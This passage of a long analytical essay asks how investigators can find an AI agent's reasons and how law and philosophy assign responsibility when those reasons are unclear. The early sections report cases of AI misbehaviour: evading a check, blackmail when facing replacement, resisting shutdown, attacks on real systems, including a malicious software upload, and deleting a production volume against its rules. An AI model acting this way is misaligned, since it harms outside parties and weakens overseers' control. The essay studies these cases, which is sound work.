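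The second question was whether Kimi knew the user would disapprove. The researchers reasoned that an agent that knew this would try to hide what it had done. They let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would find the workaround. Kimi did not choose a narrow review more often after evading the check than after fixing the errors.

This negative result is weak evidence. Kimi may have suspected a test or failed to understand what the choice of review would reveal. Or it may have known that the user would disapprove but been unwilling to hide what it did, like an employee who leaves early and admits it when asked. The test can detect only agents that know they have done wrong and want to hide it. The researchers conclude that the laziness was real and that they found no substantial evidence of a knowing violation, though they say they could easily be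 wrong.

The investigation came closer to identifying Kimi's reason than to establishing whether it acted knowingly. Laziness is a trait, so citing it alone would explain the workaround only as Othello's jealousy explains the murder, without identifying the reason for acting. But Kimi apparently treated the fact that fixing the errors would be a lot of work as a reason to use the workaround.

### Belief in a simulation

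Researchers designed these three cases as experiments. In 2026, Anthropic used similar methods to investigate real incidents in which its models had attacked outside computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

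Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that account and said it should not have relied only on what Claude had said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of prompt counterfactuals, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It had also written several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. These results suggest that the upload did not depend on a firm belief that the environment was simulated. The model may still have believed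 this to some degree, since conclusive evidence that the environment was real made it stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, apparently for a different reason. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it because the company shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its mistaken belief about permission therefore seems to have affected what it did, unlike Mythos 5's professed belief about the simulation.

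In a third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, apparently acting for a good reason. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. The realisation may well have been its reason for stopping in the original run, even though the model does not reliably respond to that reason.

### What an edit changes

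Prompt counterfactuals are informative only if investigators know what they have changed. This can be difficult to know, as in the blackmail scenario, where a model learns that an executive plans to replace it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

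The instruction may have pushed the model into drastic action, with self-preservation playing little part. It might instead have drawn the model's attention to the threat, so that the model blackmailed the executive to protect itself or its goals. The model may also have taken the instruction as a hint about what the scenario's designers wanted. All three explanations predict a large fall in blackmail after the edit. The edit shows that the instruction was a powerful trigger, but investigators would need further experiments to find the model's reason for the blackmail.

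An edit can also remove less than investigators intend. In the funding-email case, the researchers checked the edit meant to remove the ethical motive by asking Kimi to justify its changes to the email. After the edit, Kimi no longer mentioned human rights, but it still cited some ethical concern in 26% of cases, down from 84%. Some of the 35% of runs in which it still disclosed the surveillance may therefore have had an ethical motive, so the result may understate how much ethics mattered.

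Another danger is that investigators who try enough edits will probably find one that makes almost any behaviour disappear, and can then present whatever they removed as the explanation. Google DeepMind guarded against this by developing its clearer shutdown instructions on Gemini and then applying them unchanged to o3 and o4-mini. Predicting results before running an experiment, such as the smooth decline with fewer type errors, gives similar protection.

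The rates are also uncertain, because another language model usually decides whether each run counts as an instance of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of responses under several judging rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. If the judge stays the same, this uncertainty probably doesn't explain a fall from 65% to 35%, but it may explain a difference of a few percentage points.

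### Incidents that are hard to rerun

All these methods require investigators to put the agent back in the situation where it acted. This takes at least the full record of its messages and a copy of its files as they were at the time. If the agent used outside services that have since changed, investigators would also have to simulate those services' responses. Nobody has published the necessary records for PocketOS, so outsiders cannot run these tests on the deletion.

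*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) mentions that a study of an autonomous agent identified the randomness of a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what it did. Randomness is less of an obstacle to model forensics than this suggests, because prompt counterfactuals require many runs from the same starting point, not an exact repeat of the original run. It mainly limits what the rates of an action across those runs can establish about the single run that caused the damage.

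A rerun can also differ from the original incident in the respect that matters. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they would attack a real system that they had convinced themselves was a simulation.

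### Motives and triggers

A more basic objection is that there may be no coherent motive to find. A language model might represent something as true at one token and not at the next, or its behaviour might depend on influences that have nothing to do with the Assistant character. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concedes that ascribing humanlike motivations to models may not always make sense. It tries to avoid the problem by defining motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts.

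This definition is close to Dennett's view of beliefs and desires, and it makes claims about motives testable. If Kimi K2 Thinking is lazy in this sense, the amount of work involved should help predict what it does in other tasks too. But the definition also covers factors that aren't reasons. If a sentence makes a model reckless wherever it appears, it is a simple factor that explains behaviour across contexts, even though the model might never treat anything in that sentence as a reason for acting. Investigators still have to check whether the agent's behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given the supposed reason, as Gemini's did when it had already finished its task.

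One critic of this research proposes giving up the search for motives, noting how easily changes in wording altered R1's loyalty to a previous instance and Kimi K2 Thinking's judgement of its own conduct. The critic argues that the question of what a model wants may have no determinate answer, but that researchers can already use prompt counterfactuals to find determinate answers about what triggers a behaviour and how easily it changes.

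The critic is right that the experiments directly measure only what triggers an action, and that motives have to be inferred. For some purposes, knowing the trigger is enough. A developer who learns that a particular instruction raises the rate of blackmail can delete the instruction without knowing why it had that effect.

A list of triggers does not show what an agent will do in an untested situation. The hypothesis that Gemini was trying to finish its task predicted that it would accept a shutdown after finishing it, which a record of the wordings that had previously made it resist would not have predicted. Triggers are also not always more determinate than motives. In the funding-email case, whether the country was a trigger depended on which other concerns were present. And a developer choosing between a simple filter and stronger protection needs to know whether the agent understood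 that it was doing something forbidden, which is a question about what it believed.

The critic's position is more convincing where the triggers have no common theme. If many more results were like the unexplained effect of the legal statements, the best account of an agent might be a long list of conditions rather than a simple motive. The researchers themselves come close to accepting this for some single runs. Models sometimes present poor work as a success, and it can be unclear whether they are misleading the user or are not capable enough to do better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that the difference may be undefined within one run, but that researchers could still give a compelling answer by checking whether the behaviour becomes more common when the task is harder, when oversight is weaker or when the model has more to gain.

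## Legal duties to state reasons and legal findings of intent

Researchers can leave a question about a model's motives open when the evidence is insufficient, but lenders and courts have less freedom to do so. A lender that refuses someone credit has to notify the applicant within 30 days and give its reasons, at least on request. A court has to decide a case even when the evidence is poor. However, few legal rules require as full an answer as a philosopher or an investigator would want.

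### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or a failing score.

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe the "factors actually considered or scored". Naming a factor tells the applicant less than giving a motivating reason would. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly or explaining why that counted against her. If an old car lowered her score, the lender must disclose "age of automobile" even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying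 a loan.

Lenders also have some freedom in selecting the principal factors. The commentary accepts one method that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, and another that compares them with the average for all applicants. These methods can disagree. Imagine a system that scores only two factors and requires 50 points in total:

| | Income | Length of residence |
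|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average for people who barely passed | 35 | 16 |
| Shortfall by the first method | 15 | 6 |
| Average for all applicants | 28 | 22 |
| Shortfall by the second method | 8 | 12 |

The main reason for the refusal is income by the first method and length of residence by the second. This lender would probably list both. But a real system may score dozens of factors, and the commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so the choice of method may determine which reasons the applicant is given. Even though the lender knows everything about how its system reached the result, there is no single "principal reason" until someone chooses a comparison. The regulators dealt with this by allowing either method.

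When a language model decides on loans, the lender may have no table of points to consult. The lender could ask the model why it refused, but the answer might cite factors that made no difference. An appendix to the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns lenders that ticking the closest item on a sample form is not enough if they did not actually use that factor. A plausible explanation from a model seems no better. The lender would be safer changing a detail in the prompt, such as the stated income, and checking whether the decision changes.

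A lender's notice could still be incomplete if the lender used two copies of a model as in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, where one copy wrote slanted summaries and the other decided on the loans. The lender might report that it refused credit because of unstable employment, which the second copy did consider. But if the first copy had stressed employment only because of the applicant's nationality, the notice would omit what may have been the principal factor, whether the first copy had slanted its summary deliberately or by reflex.

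In 2022, the CFPB explicitly told lenders that they had to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*). The CFPB (2023) then issued a circular on whether lenders using AI could rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were inaccurate. The Bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists multiple items on AI and credit denials among the withdrawn guidance. The withdrawal removed a clear warning to lenders that cannot identify the actual factors behind a decision, but it did not exempt them, because the regulation and its commentary still require those factors.

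### Explaining automated decisions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in February 2025. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient.

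According to the full judgment, available from BAILII, the explanation Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer did not fit the decision. The company had told her that it gave equal weight to certain data about her, and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that the company should disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result.

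The Court of Justice required an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in terms that let the customer understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the actual profiling differed from what the company had told her, the company also had to explain the difference. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must submit that part to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

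This is more demanding than Regulation B, which does not require a lender to say how a factor counted, but it is still a duty to explain a mechanism. The judgment does mention the "reasons which led to that decision", but the purpose of knowing them is to let the customer contest the decision. If she learns that she would have got the contract with a different address, she can object to the use of her address without knowing what, if anything, the system inferred from it.

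For a language model, an honest counterfactual would often describe a change in a rate. For example, the model might refuse an applicant in 90% of runs, but in 20% if her address were different. The Dun & Bradstreet case concerned a scoring formula, so the court did not have to consider whether such an answer is good enough. The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR. EU legislators were still negotiating them in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

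Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision about someone on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The person affected can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A recruiter who rejects everyone an agent ranks below tenth place would have to disclose that the ranking decided the outcome, and probably what the ranking was based on. Any motivating reason in this explanation would be the recruiter's.

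It is unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86 yet. The right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the Act's postponed provisions. But the right depends on whether a system is high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the EU has postponed the classification rules for the relevant systems until 2 December 2027.

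None of these duties requires a motivating reason from an AI system. Regulation B and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment do require an account of the factors actually used in the decision, so a company cannot comply by passing on a model's rationalisation.

### But-for causes and motivating factors

Courts come closer to asking about motives in discrimination cases. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids an employer to act against an employee "because of" her sex, but people often act for several reasons at once. The leading case on mixed motives is the US Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). The accounting firm Price Waterhouse had put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership on hold. Open Casebook's *Mixed-Motive Framework* reproduces some of the partners' remarks. One called her "macho", another recommended charm school, and the man who explained the decision to her advised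 her to "walk more femininely". Partners had also complained that she was harsh with staff, which could have been a legitimate reason for the decision.

The court held that "because of" requires a judge to look at all the reasons that contributed to the decision when the firm made it. Under the leading opinion, sex played a motivating part if a truthful employer, asked for its reasons at that moment, would have included that the candidate was a woman. The firm could still avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision if it had ignored her sex. Congress changed this in 1991, so an employee now wins on liability by showing that sex was a motivating factor, and the employer only limits the remedies by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

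Imagining an employer's truthful answer reveals its reasons only if the employer knows them. Research on choice blindness gives some reason to doubt that humans do, and an AI agent's self-report would be an even weaker guide, but courts have another test.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the "but-for" test, under which something is a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. A decision can have many but-for causes, and an employer is liable if sex was one of them. The court reasoned that if an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, it fires him because of his sex. In dissent, Justice Alito objected that these two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. Investigators face the same difficulty when they edit an AI agent's prompt to test why it acted, because they must decide what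 to hold fixed.

The but-for and motivating-factor tests disagree when either of two reasons would have been enough for the decision. Suppose an employer's AI agent almost always rejects a woman with a gap in her work history. It would still reject her if only her sex or only the gap were changed, but not if both were. Neither is then a but-for cause, although both may have been motivating factors. The parties can test these alternatives by rerunning the agent with the details changed, whereas a court can only guess what a human recruiter would have done.

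Random sampling complicates the but-for test. If an agent rejects women in 30% of runs and otherwise identical men in 10%, at least 20 of every 30 rejected women would have been accepted as men. For any one of them, her sex more likely than not made the difference, which meets the usual civil standard of proof. If the agent rejected 20% of the men, the same argument would show only that at least 10 of every 30 rejected women would have been accepted as men, and a woman relying on it would lose. The motivating-factor test might help her, but she would have to persuade the court that a higher chance of rejection amounts to a motive, and that the motive was in some sense the employer's.

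### The programmer's state of mind

A court in Singapore had to decide whose knowledge counts when a computer program makes a contract. An error at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine allowed a trading program owned by the company B2C2 to sell Ether, a digital currency, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued unilateral mistake, a doctrine that generally prevents a party from enforcing a contract if it knew the other side was fundamentally mistaken about the terms. But the trades were automatic, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them as they happened.

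In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which Quoine lost, a majority of four judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the knowledge of B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen. They reasoned that an algorithm of this kind generally does only what its programmer set it to do, according to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* describes the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. The judges considered what he knew at any time from writing the program until the trades took place. Asia Law Network reports that they found no actual knowledge of a mistake, and that Quoine's mistake concerned how its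 platform worked, not the terms of the contracts.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, a test that does not depend on anyone's actual thoughts. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a serious error.

The majority's approach gives a determinate answer because it replaces a question about a program with one about a person. This approach will not transfer easily to language models. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the problem for systems that can give different outputs from the same input, but randomness is only part of the problem. Even if an agent's developer removed all randomness, nobody would have chosen its responses in the way Boonen chose prices. An agent could delete a volume to fix a credential without anyone at Anthropic, Cursor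 or PocketOS ever having considered whether it should.

Making the agent a legal person would not obviously help. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom courts can find, question and replace. An AI agent may act without such a person. Rajagopalan concludes that the difficult issue is enforcement, not legal status.

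### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would make much of this search for a state of mind unnecessary. They assume that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability required an intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with an AI agent, and Ayres and Balkin think this substitution should not lower anyone's duty of care.

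They propose two remedies, both with precedents in the law on humans and corporations. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

Their main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents a list of crimes by a real person, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model was malicious. They would treat it like a defective product and ask whether its designers chose training data carefully, tested the model and added reasonable filters. A human who asks for the list and publishes it has intentions, so the ordinary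 rules would mostly apply to them.

Ayres and Balkin explain that the law sometimes requires a subjective mental state for humans because people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may stop saying things worth saying. They see no such reason to excuse a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. This seems right about the program, though strict rules could still lead a cautious company to block useful answers. They reply in part that defamation liability already restricts what listeners can hear.

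Their presumption about intention is less convincing. They cite a rule that treats people as intending results they know to be certain or substantially certain, but their presumption for AI covers anything reasonable and foreseeable. Careless people also cause foreseeable harm, so the presumption would treat much negligence as intention. It also conflicts with Ward and colleagues' formal definition of intention, under which an agent that deletes data to clear an error need not intend to lose the data. A court could avoid this by using only the reasonableness standard.

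On that standard, a lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion would not depend on why the agent acted. The parties would argue about Railway's token design, the safeguards in Cursor and the model, and PocketOS's handling of the token. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a paper on American negligence law, argues that excusing a developer because nobody could have foreseen the particular sequence of steps that led to the harm would put responsibility in the wrong place. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

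### Treating machine conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, consider it a mistake to exclude AI systems from the law of intent. In their view, legal intent has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review.

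Gervais and Nay therefore propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far the system chose its own actions and strategies
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its designers encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was, for instance whether its users were children

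Their own experiments concern the first two factors. In fifty trials with repeated failures, agents never drifted from their assigned goal, and some switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand to get around a constraint. This is good evidence that an agent is pursuing some goal, but weaker evidence of which one, since Gemini's persistence in avoiding shutdown was at first compatible with both wanting to survive and wanting to finish its task.

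The other three factors are not evidence of an aim. Opacity is the oddest, because on this proposal the less anyone can find out about why a system acted, the stronger the case for treating its conduct as intentional. This makes sense as a rule about who should bear the consequences of ignorance, though it would be absurd as a finding about the system. Gervais and Nay suggest that when a company controls a system but cannot explain its behaviour, courts could draw conclusions against the company or demand less proof from the person harmed.

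They do not want to punish AI systems. They would use attributed intent to hold developers, deployers and users responsible, and it could be enough for a civil claim without being enough for a crime. For criminal cases, they prefer offences that target people who knowingly expose others to serious danger by deploying a system. Their position is so far closer to Ayres and Balkin's than it first appears. The proposals differ most where the law attaches extra consequences to intent. For example, American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for "willful" copyright infringement. Ayres and Balkin say that a language model cannot infringe willfully, and they would ask whether its makers took reasonable precautions. But under the five factors, a court could in principle treat the model's copying as intentional and attribute it to the company.

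A definition of machine intent might also be useful before anything goes wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the laws that bind humans, many of which refer to intent. If an agent may not send a message with intent to defraud, the agent and the developers who test it need some way to distinguish that from sending a message that merely turns out to be false. For this purpose, the experimental methods that track an agent's beliefs and goals would be more useful than a presumption that it intends every foreseeable result of its actions.

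### Where the law needs a determinate reason

The rules can be sorted by what someone has to establish and whether that includes a reason for acting:

| Rule | What someone has to establish | Is a determinate reason needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The factors that counted most | No |
| GDPR, as in Dun & Bradstreet | The procedure applied and how personal data affected the result | No |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not the system's |
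| Negligence and defective design | Unreasonable conduct or design, and the harm it caused | No |
| Unilateral mistake, as in *Quoine* | What the programmer knew, and whether he exploited it | Partly, but the programmer's |
| Discrimination, but-for test | That sex made a difference | No, a cause is enough |
| Discrimination, motivating-factor test | That sex was one of the reasons | Yes |
| Crimes that require purpose | What the defendant was trying to achieve | Yes, a human's or a corporation's |

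Criminal law requires proof of a person's reasons less often than the word "intent" suggests. Gervais and Nay note that the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Only purpose concerns what someone was trying to achieve. Knowledge and recklessness concern what the person believed about the results or the risk, and negligence does not require any particular belief. A prosecutor who must prove that a manager knew his agent was sending false invoices does not also have to prove why he let it continue.

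Where a rule does require a reason, courts can reach a verdict without finding one by assigning the burden of proof. A woman who claims that sex was a motivating factor in an agent's decision loses if the evidence fits her account and the employer's equally well. The verdict is the same whether the agent's reason is indeterminate or merely unknown. If she proves her claim, the burden shifts to the employer, which can limit the remedies by showing that the decision would have been the same without that factor.

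The verdict can therefore be determinate even when the reason is not, but it depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The company usually has the prompts, the logs and the means to rerun the agent, while the person harmed may have only a rejection letter. If that person always had to prove the reason, a company could help its case by keeping fewer records. This is a good argument for letting courts draw conclusions against a company that cannot explain why its agent acted, as Gervais and Nay suggest.

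## Answerability and blame when the reason is indeterminate

A court can decide who loses a case even when nobody can prove why something happened. But people who have been harmed often want a justification from whoever harmed them, as well as a verdict.

Philosophers call a person answerable for an act if it makes sense to demand that she justify it. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that this is the only kind of moral responsibility. Nobody is answerable for her height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause. But people are answerable for more than their deliberate actions. A woman's contempt for a colleague usually reflects her judgement of what he deserves, so we can ask her to justify it. Smith's view grew out of T. M. Scanlon's work, though Scanlon later stopped connecting moral criticism with a demand for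 justification.

### One kind of responsibility or three

In *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviews, David Shoemaker says there are three kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses her character, and it may then earn her admiration or disdain. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgement about reasons, which makes approval or disapproval appropriate. She is accountable for it if it shows how much regard she has for others, which makes gratitude or anger appropriate. A psychopath's cruelty, for example, is attributable to him and deserves disdain. But Shoemaker thinks he is not accountable for it, because being angry at him means demanding that he appreciate what he has done to his victim, which he cannot do.

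Smith replies that accountability is just answerability for breaking an obligation. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George ignores his wife's hints every year and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers; in another, he has affairs. His wife has far more reason to be angry about the affairs, but Smith thinks George is answerable for both in the same sense. Smith also denies that attributability alone is a kind of responsibility. We don't call a woman a coward for staying indoors if we know that severe obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps her there.

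The dispute between Shoemaker and Smith matters when we know an AI agent's tendencies but not its reason for a particular action. On Shoemaker's view, we might call an agent reckless because it regularly works around obstacles, provided it has a character at all. For Smith, "reckless" would be a moral criticism only if we could also ask the agent to justify what it did. Otherwise the word would only describe the agent, as "dangerous" describes a road.

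### Whether the demand presupposes a reason

Smith's account seems to require that the agent acted for a reason. She need not have thought about her reasons or remember them, but it must be reasonable to expect her to defend them. She can therefore be answerable even if her reason is undiscovered, and if she acted for several reasons, she may have to defend them all. Cases where the reason is indeterminate are harder to assess. If the agent acted for some reason on every acceptable interpretation, but no fact determines which reason it was, she might satisfy Smith's condition even though she could not truthfully name a specific reason.

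Shoemaker's version is more demanding. As Talbert describes it, we can reasonably ask an answerable agent why she did something rather than not, so she must be able to weigh reasons on both sides. An AI agent that only sometimes deletes a volume in the same situation may have no answer to this contrastive question, even if it deleted the volume for a reason.

Hubbs (2013) argues in *Answerability without Answers* that people can be answerable without having any justification to give. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" accepts that the question of why he stole applies to him, unlike someone who took a thing she believed was hers. The question is both a request for information and a demand that he defend the theft or disavow it. He can disavow it by admitting that it was unjustified. By this standard, an AI agent with no determinate reason could still meet the demand. The PocketOS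 agent seemed to do so when it admitted breaking its rules, although a disavowal is worth little if it does not commit the agent to anything.

Lilian O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, separates answerability from reasons. Suppose a woman who intends to take the number 78 bus starts boarding the 550. A bystander who asks "Why aren't you getting on the 78?" probably wants to point out a mistake in carrying out her plan, not to learn why she is going to town. O'Brien calls the requirements of carrying out a plan practical standards. An agent working on a staging environment should check that whatever it deletes belongs to staging. Whether the PocketOS agent was trying to clear the mismatch or to finish the task, it needed to make this check, so we can criticise it for not doing so. This criticism concerns how well the agent acted, and O'Brien does not regard such answerability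 as a kind of moral responsibility.

### Whether a human overseer needs the system's reasons

People can also demand justification from a human who relied on an AI system. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such a person often needs to know the system's reasons in order to be responsible for the decision. Their example is Herbert, a manager who uses an AI system to help him choose among job applicants. He considers April, a Black woman, one of the best three, but the system leaves her out of its top three. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

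1. When an AI system contributes to a serious wrong, it should be possible to hold someone responsible.
2. This often requires a human to make the final decision.
3. People are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters morally.
4. Someone who relies on an AI recommendation is often not in that position without an explanation of the recommendation.
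5. An explanation that gives the system's reasons is especially suitable.
6. Therefore, the human should often have the system's reasons.

Premise 1 is unaffected if the system has no determinate reasons. Baum and colleagues defend it partly by pointing out that people are more careful when others can blame them. They also compare April with the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. People built and used the system that harmed April, so it seems unjust if she has nobody to blame either. Neither argument depends on what went on inside the system.

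Premise 2 also survives. Its main support is that many people contribute to an AI system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen a particular error. They may even have built the best system possible. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions where little is at stake or there is no time to involve a human. The PocketOS deletion was not such a case. It took nine seconds, but nothing about the task required it to happen before someone could approve it.

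Premise 3 concerns what the human knows about his own act. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he may not know that he is discriminating against her. Whether he is discriminating may depend on why the system ranked her low. If no fact settles whether the reason was her race or her work history, there may also be no fact about whether he is discriminating for him to know. He could still learn that he is rejecting someone whom the system would have ranked higher if she were white. That description of his act also matters morally, and he can test it by rerunning the system.

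Baum and colleagues support premise 4 with the disagreement between Herbert and the system. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Since Herbert cannot tell which is true, either choice would be arbitrary. They concede that the system's track record can sometimes help. But Herbert's own record may be equally good, and it is hard to establish whether past appointments were the best available.

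However, Herbert can resolve the disagreement without knowing the system's own reason. If someone suggests that people like April leave early, he can check the company's records. If the claim is true, it counts against appointing her whether or not it influenced the system. A true and respectable consideration could still hide a bias, so he should also check whether changing her race changes the ranking. Premise 4 therefore remains plausible if "explanation" includes the results of such tests.

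Indeterminacy threatens premise 5 most, because there would be no determinate reasons to give. Baum and colleagues prefer reasons to counterfactuals because a counterfactual can be ambiguous. Suppose Yale admitted April only because her mother bribed the university, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. The system may treat the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree, as evidence of bad character, or as both. Herbert might agree with one of these assessments and reject the other.

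He could learn more by comparing April with an otherwise identical applicant who has neither a Yale degree nor a mother who paid a bribe. If the system ranks the two the same, the bribe only cancels April's degree, but if it ranks April lower, the bribe also counts against her. If such tests gave no consistent answer, anyone who chose one of these two explanations would be inventing a distinction.

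For systems without a reasoning process, Baum and colleagues fall back on interpreting the system's behaviour, for instance by building a simpler model that makes similar recommendations in similar cases and inferring reasons from it. Graff denies that this kind of explanation gives a system's reasons, while *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends explaining a system's outputs this way. Even if that defence succeeds, two simple models might fit equally well and suggest different reasons. Herbert could then check the considerations each model suggests, but he could not learn from either why the system ranked April as it did.

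### The responsibility gap

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm for which nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues take the term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* that the worry arises because people are morally responsible for harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it. When a system learns its own behaviour, perhaps no person meets both conditions, which leaves a gap unless the system itself is responsible.

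Indeterminate reasons widen this gap less than one might expect. A developer who learned an agent's motive after a deletion would still not have had control over the deletion. Developers can also foresee harm without knowing the motive. Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 often worked around obstacles without asking. That made harm of this general kind foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular command.

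Keshet holds that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but this does not show that any of them had the control and foresight that responsibility requires. Kiener proposes a form of answerability that requires neither. On his view, people are answerable for harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

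His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver owes it to the parents to acknowledge his part in the death, explain the care he took and assure them that he respects their moral claims. It would be callous to call the death bad luck and walk away.

According to Kiener, many people are answerable for what an AI does. In one of his examples, a self-driving car crashes because Carol's software mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road and Dan has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither problem would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault, but both are answerable for the whole crash. Adding more contributors does not free anyone from being answerable, though it may affect how strongly each is obliged to answer.

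Shoemaker would disagree, since he thinks the lorry driver is not answerable for an accident that reflects no judgement of his. Kiener's proposal also does not give April everything Baum and colleagues want for her. She wants someone she can rightly blame, but everyone who is answerable to her might truthfully say that they did their best, so perhaps none of them would deserve her anger. They could still answer her even if the system's reason were indeterminate, because they would be explaining their own conduct.

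### Five practices compared

How much indeterminacy matters depends on what people want to do with the answer:

| Practice | What has to be true | What could replace the agent's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming the agent | It can be a target of blame, and it acted from a bad motive or without proper care | Only what all acceptable interpretations have in common |
| Holding a person answerable | The person contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it | A record of events and the person's own reasons |
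| Choosing a repair | The repair would make a repetition less likely | A record of events, or reruns with the repair in place |
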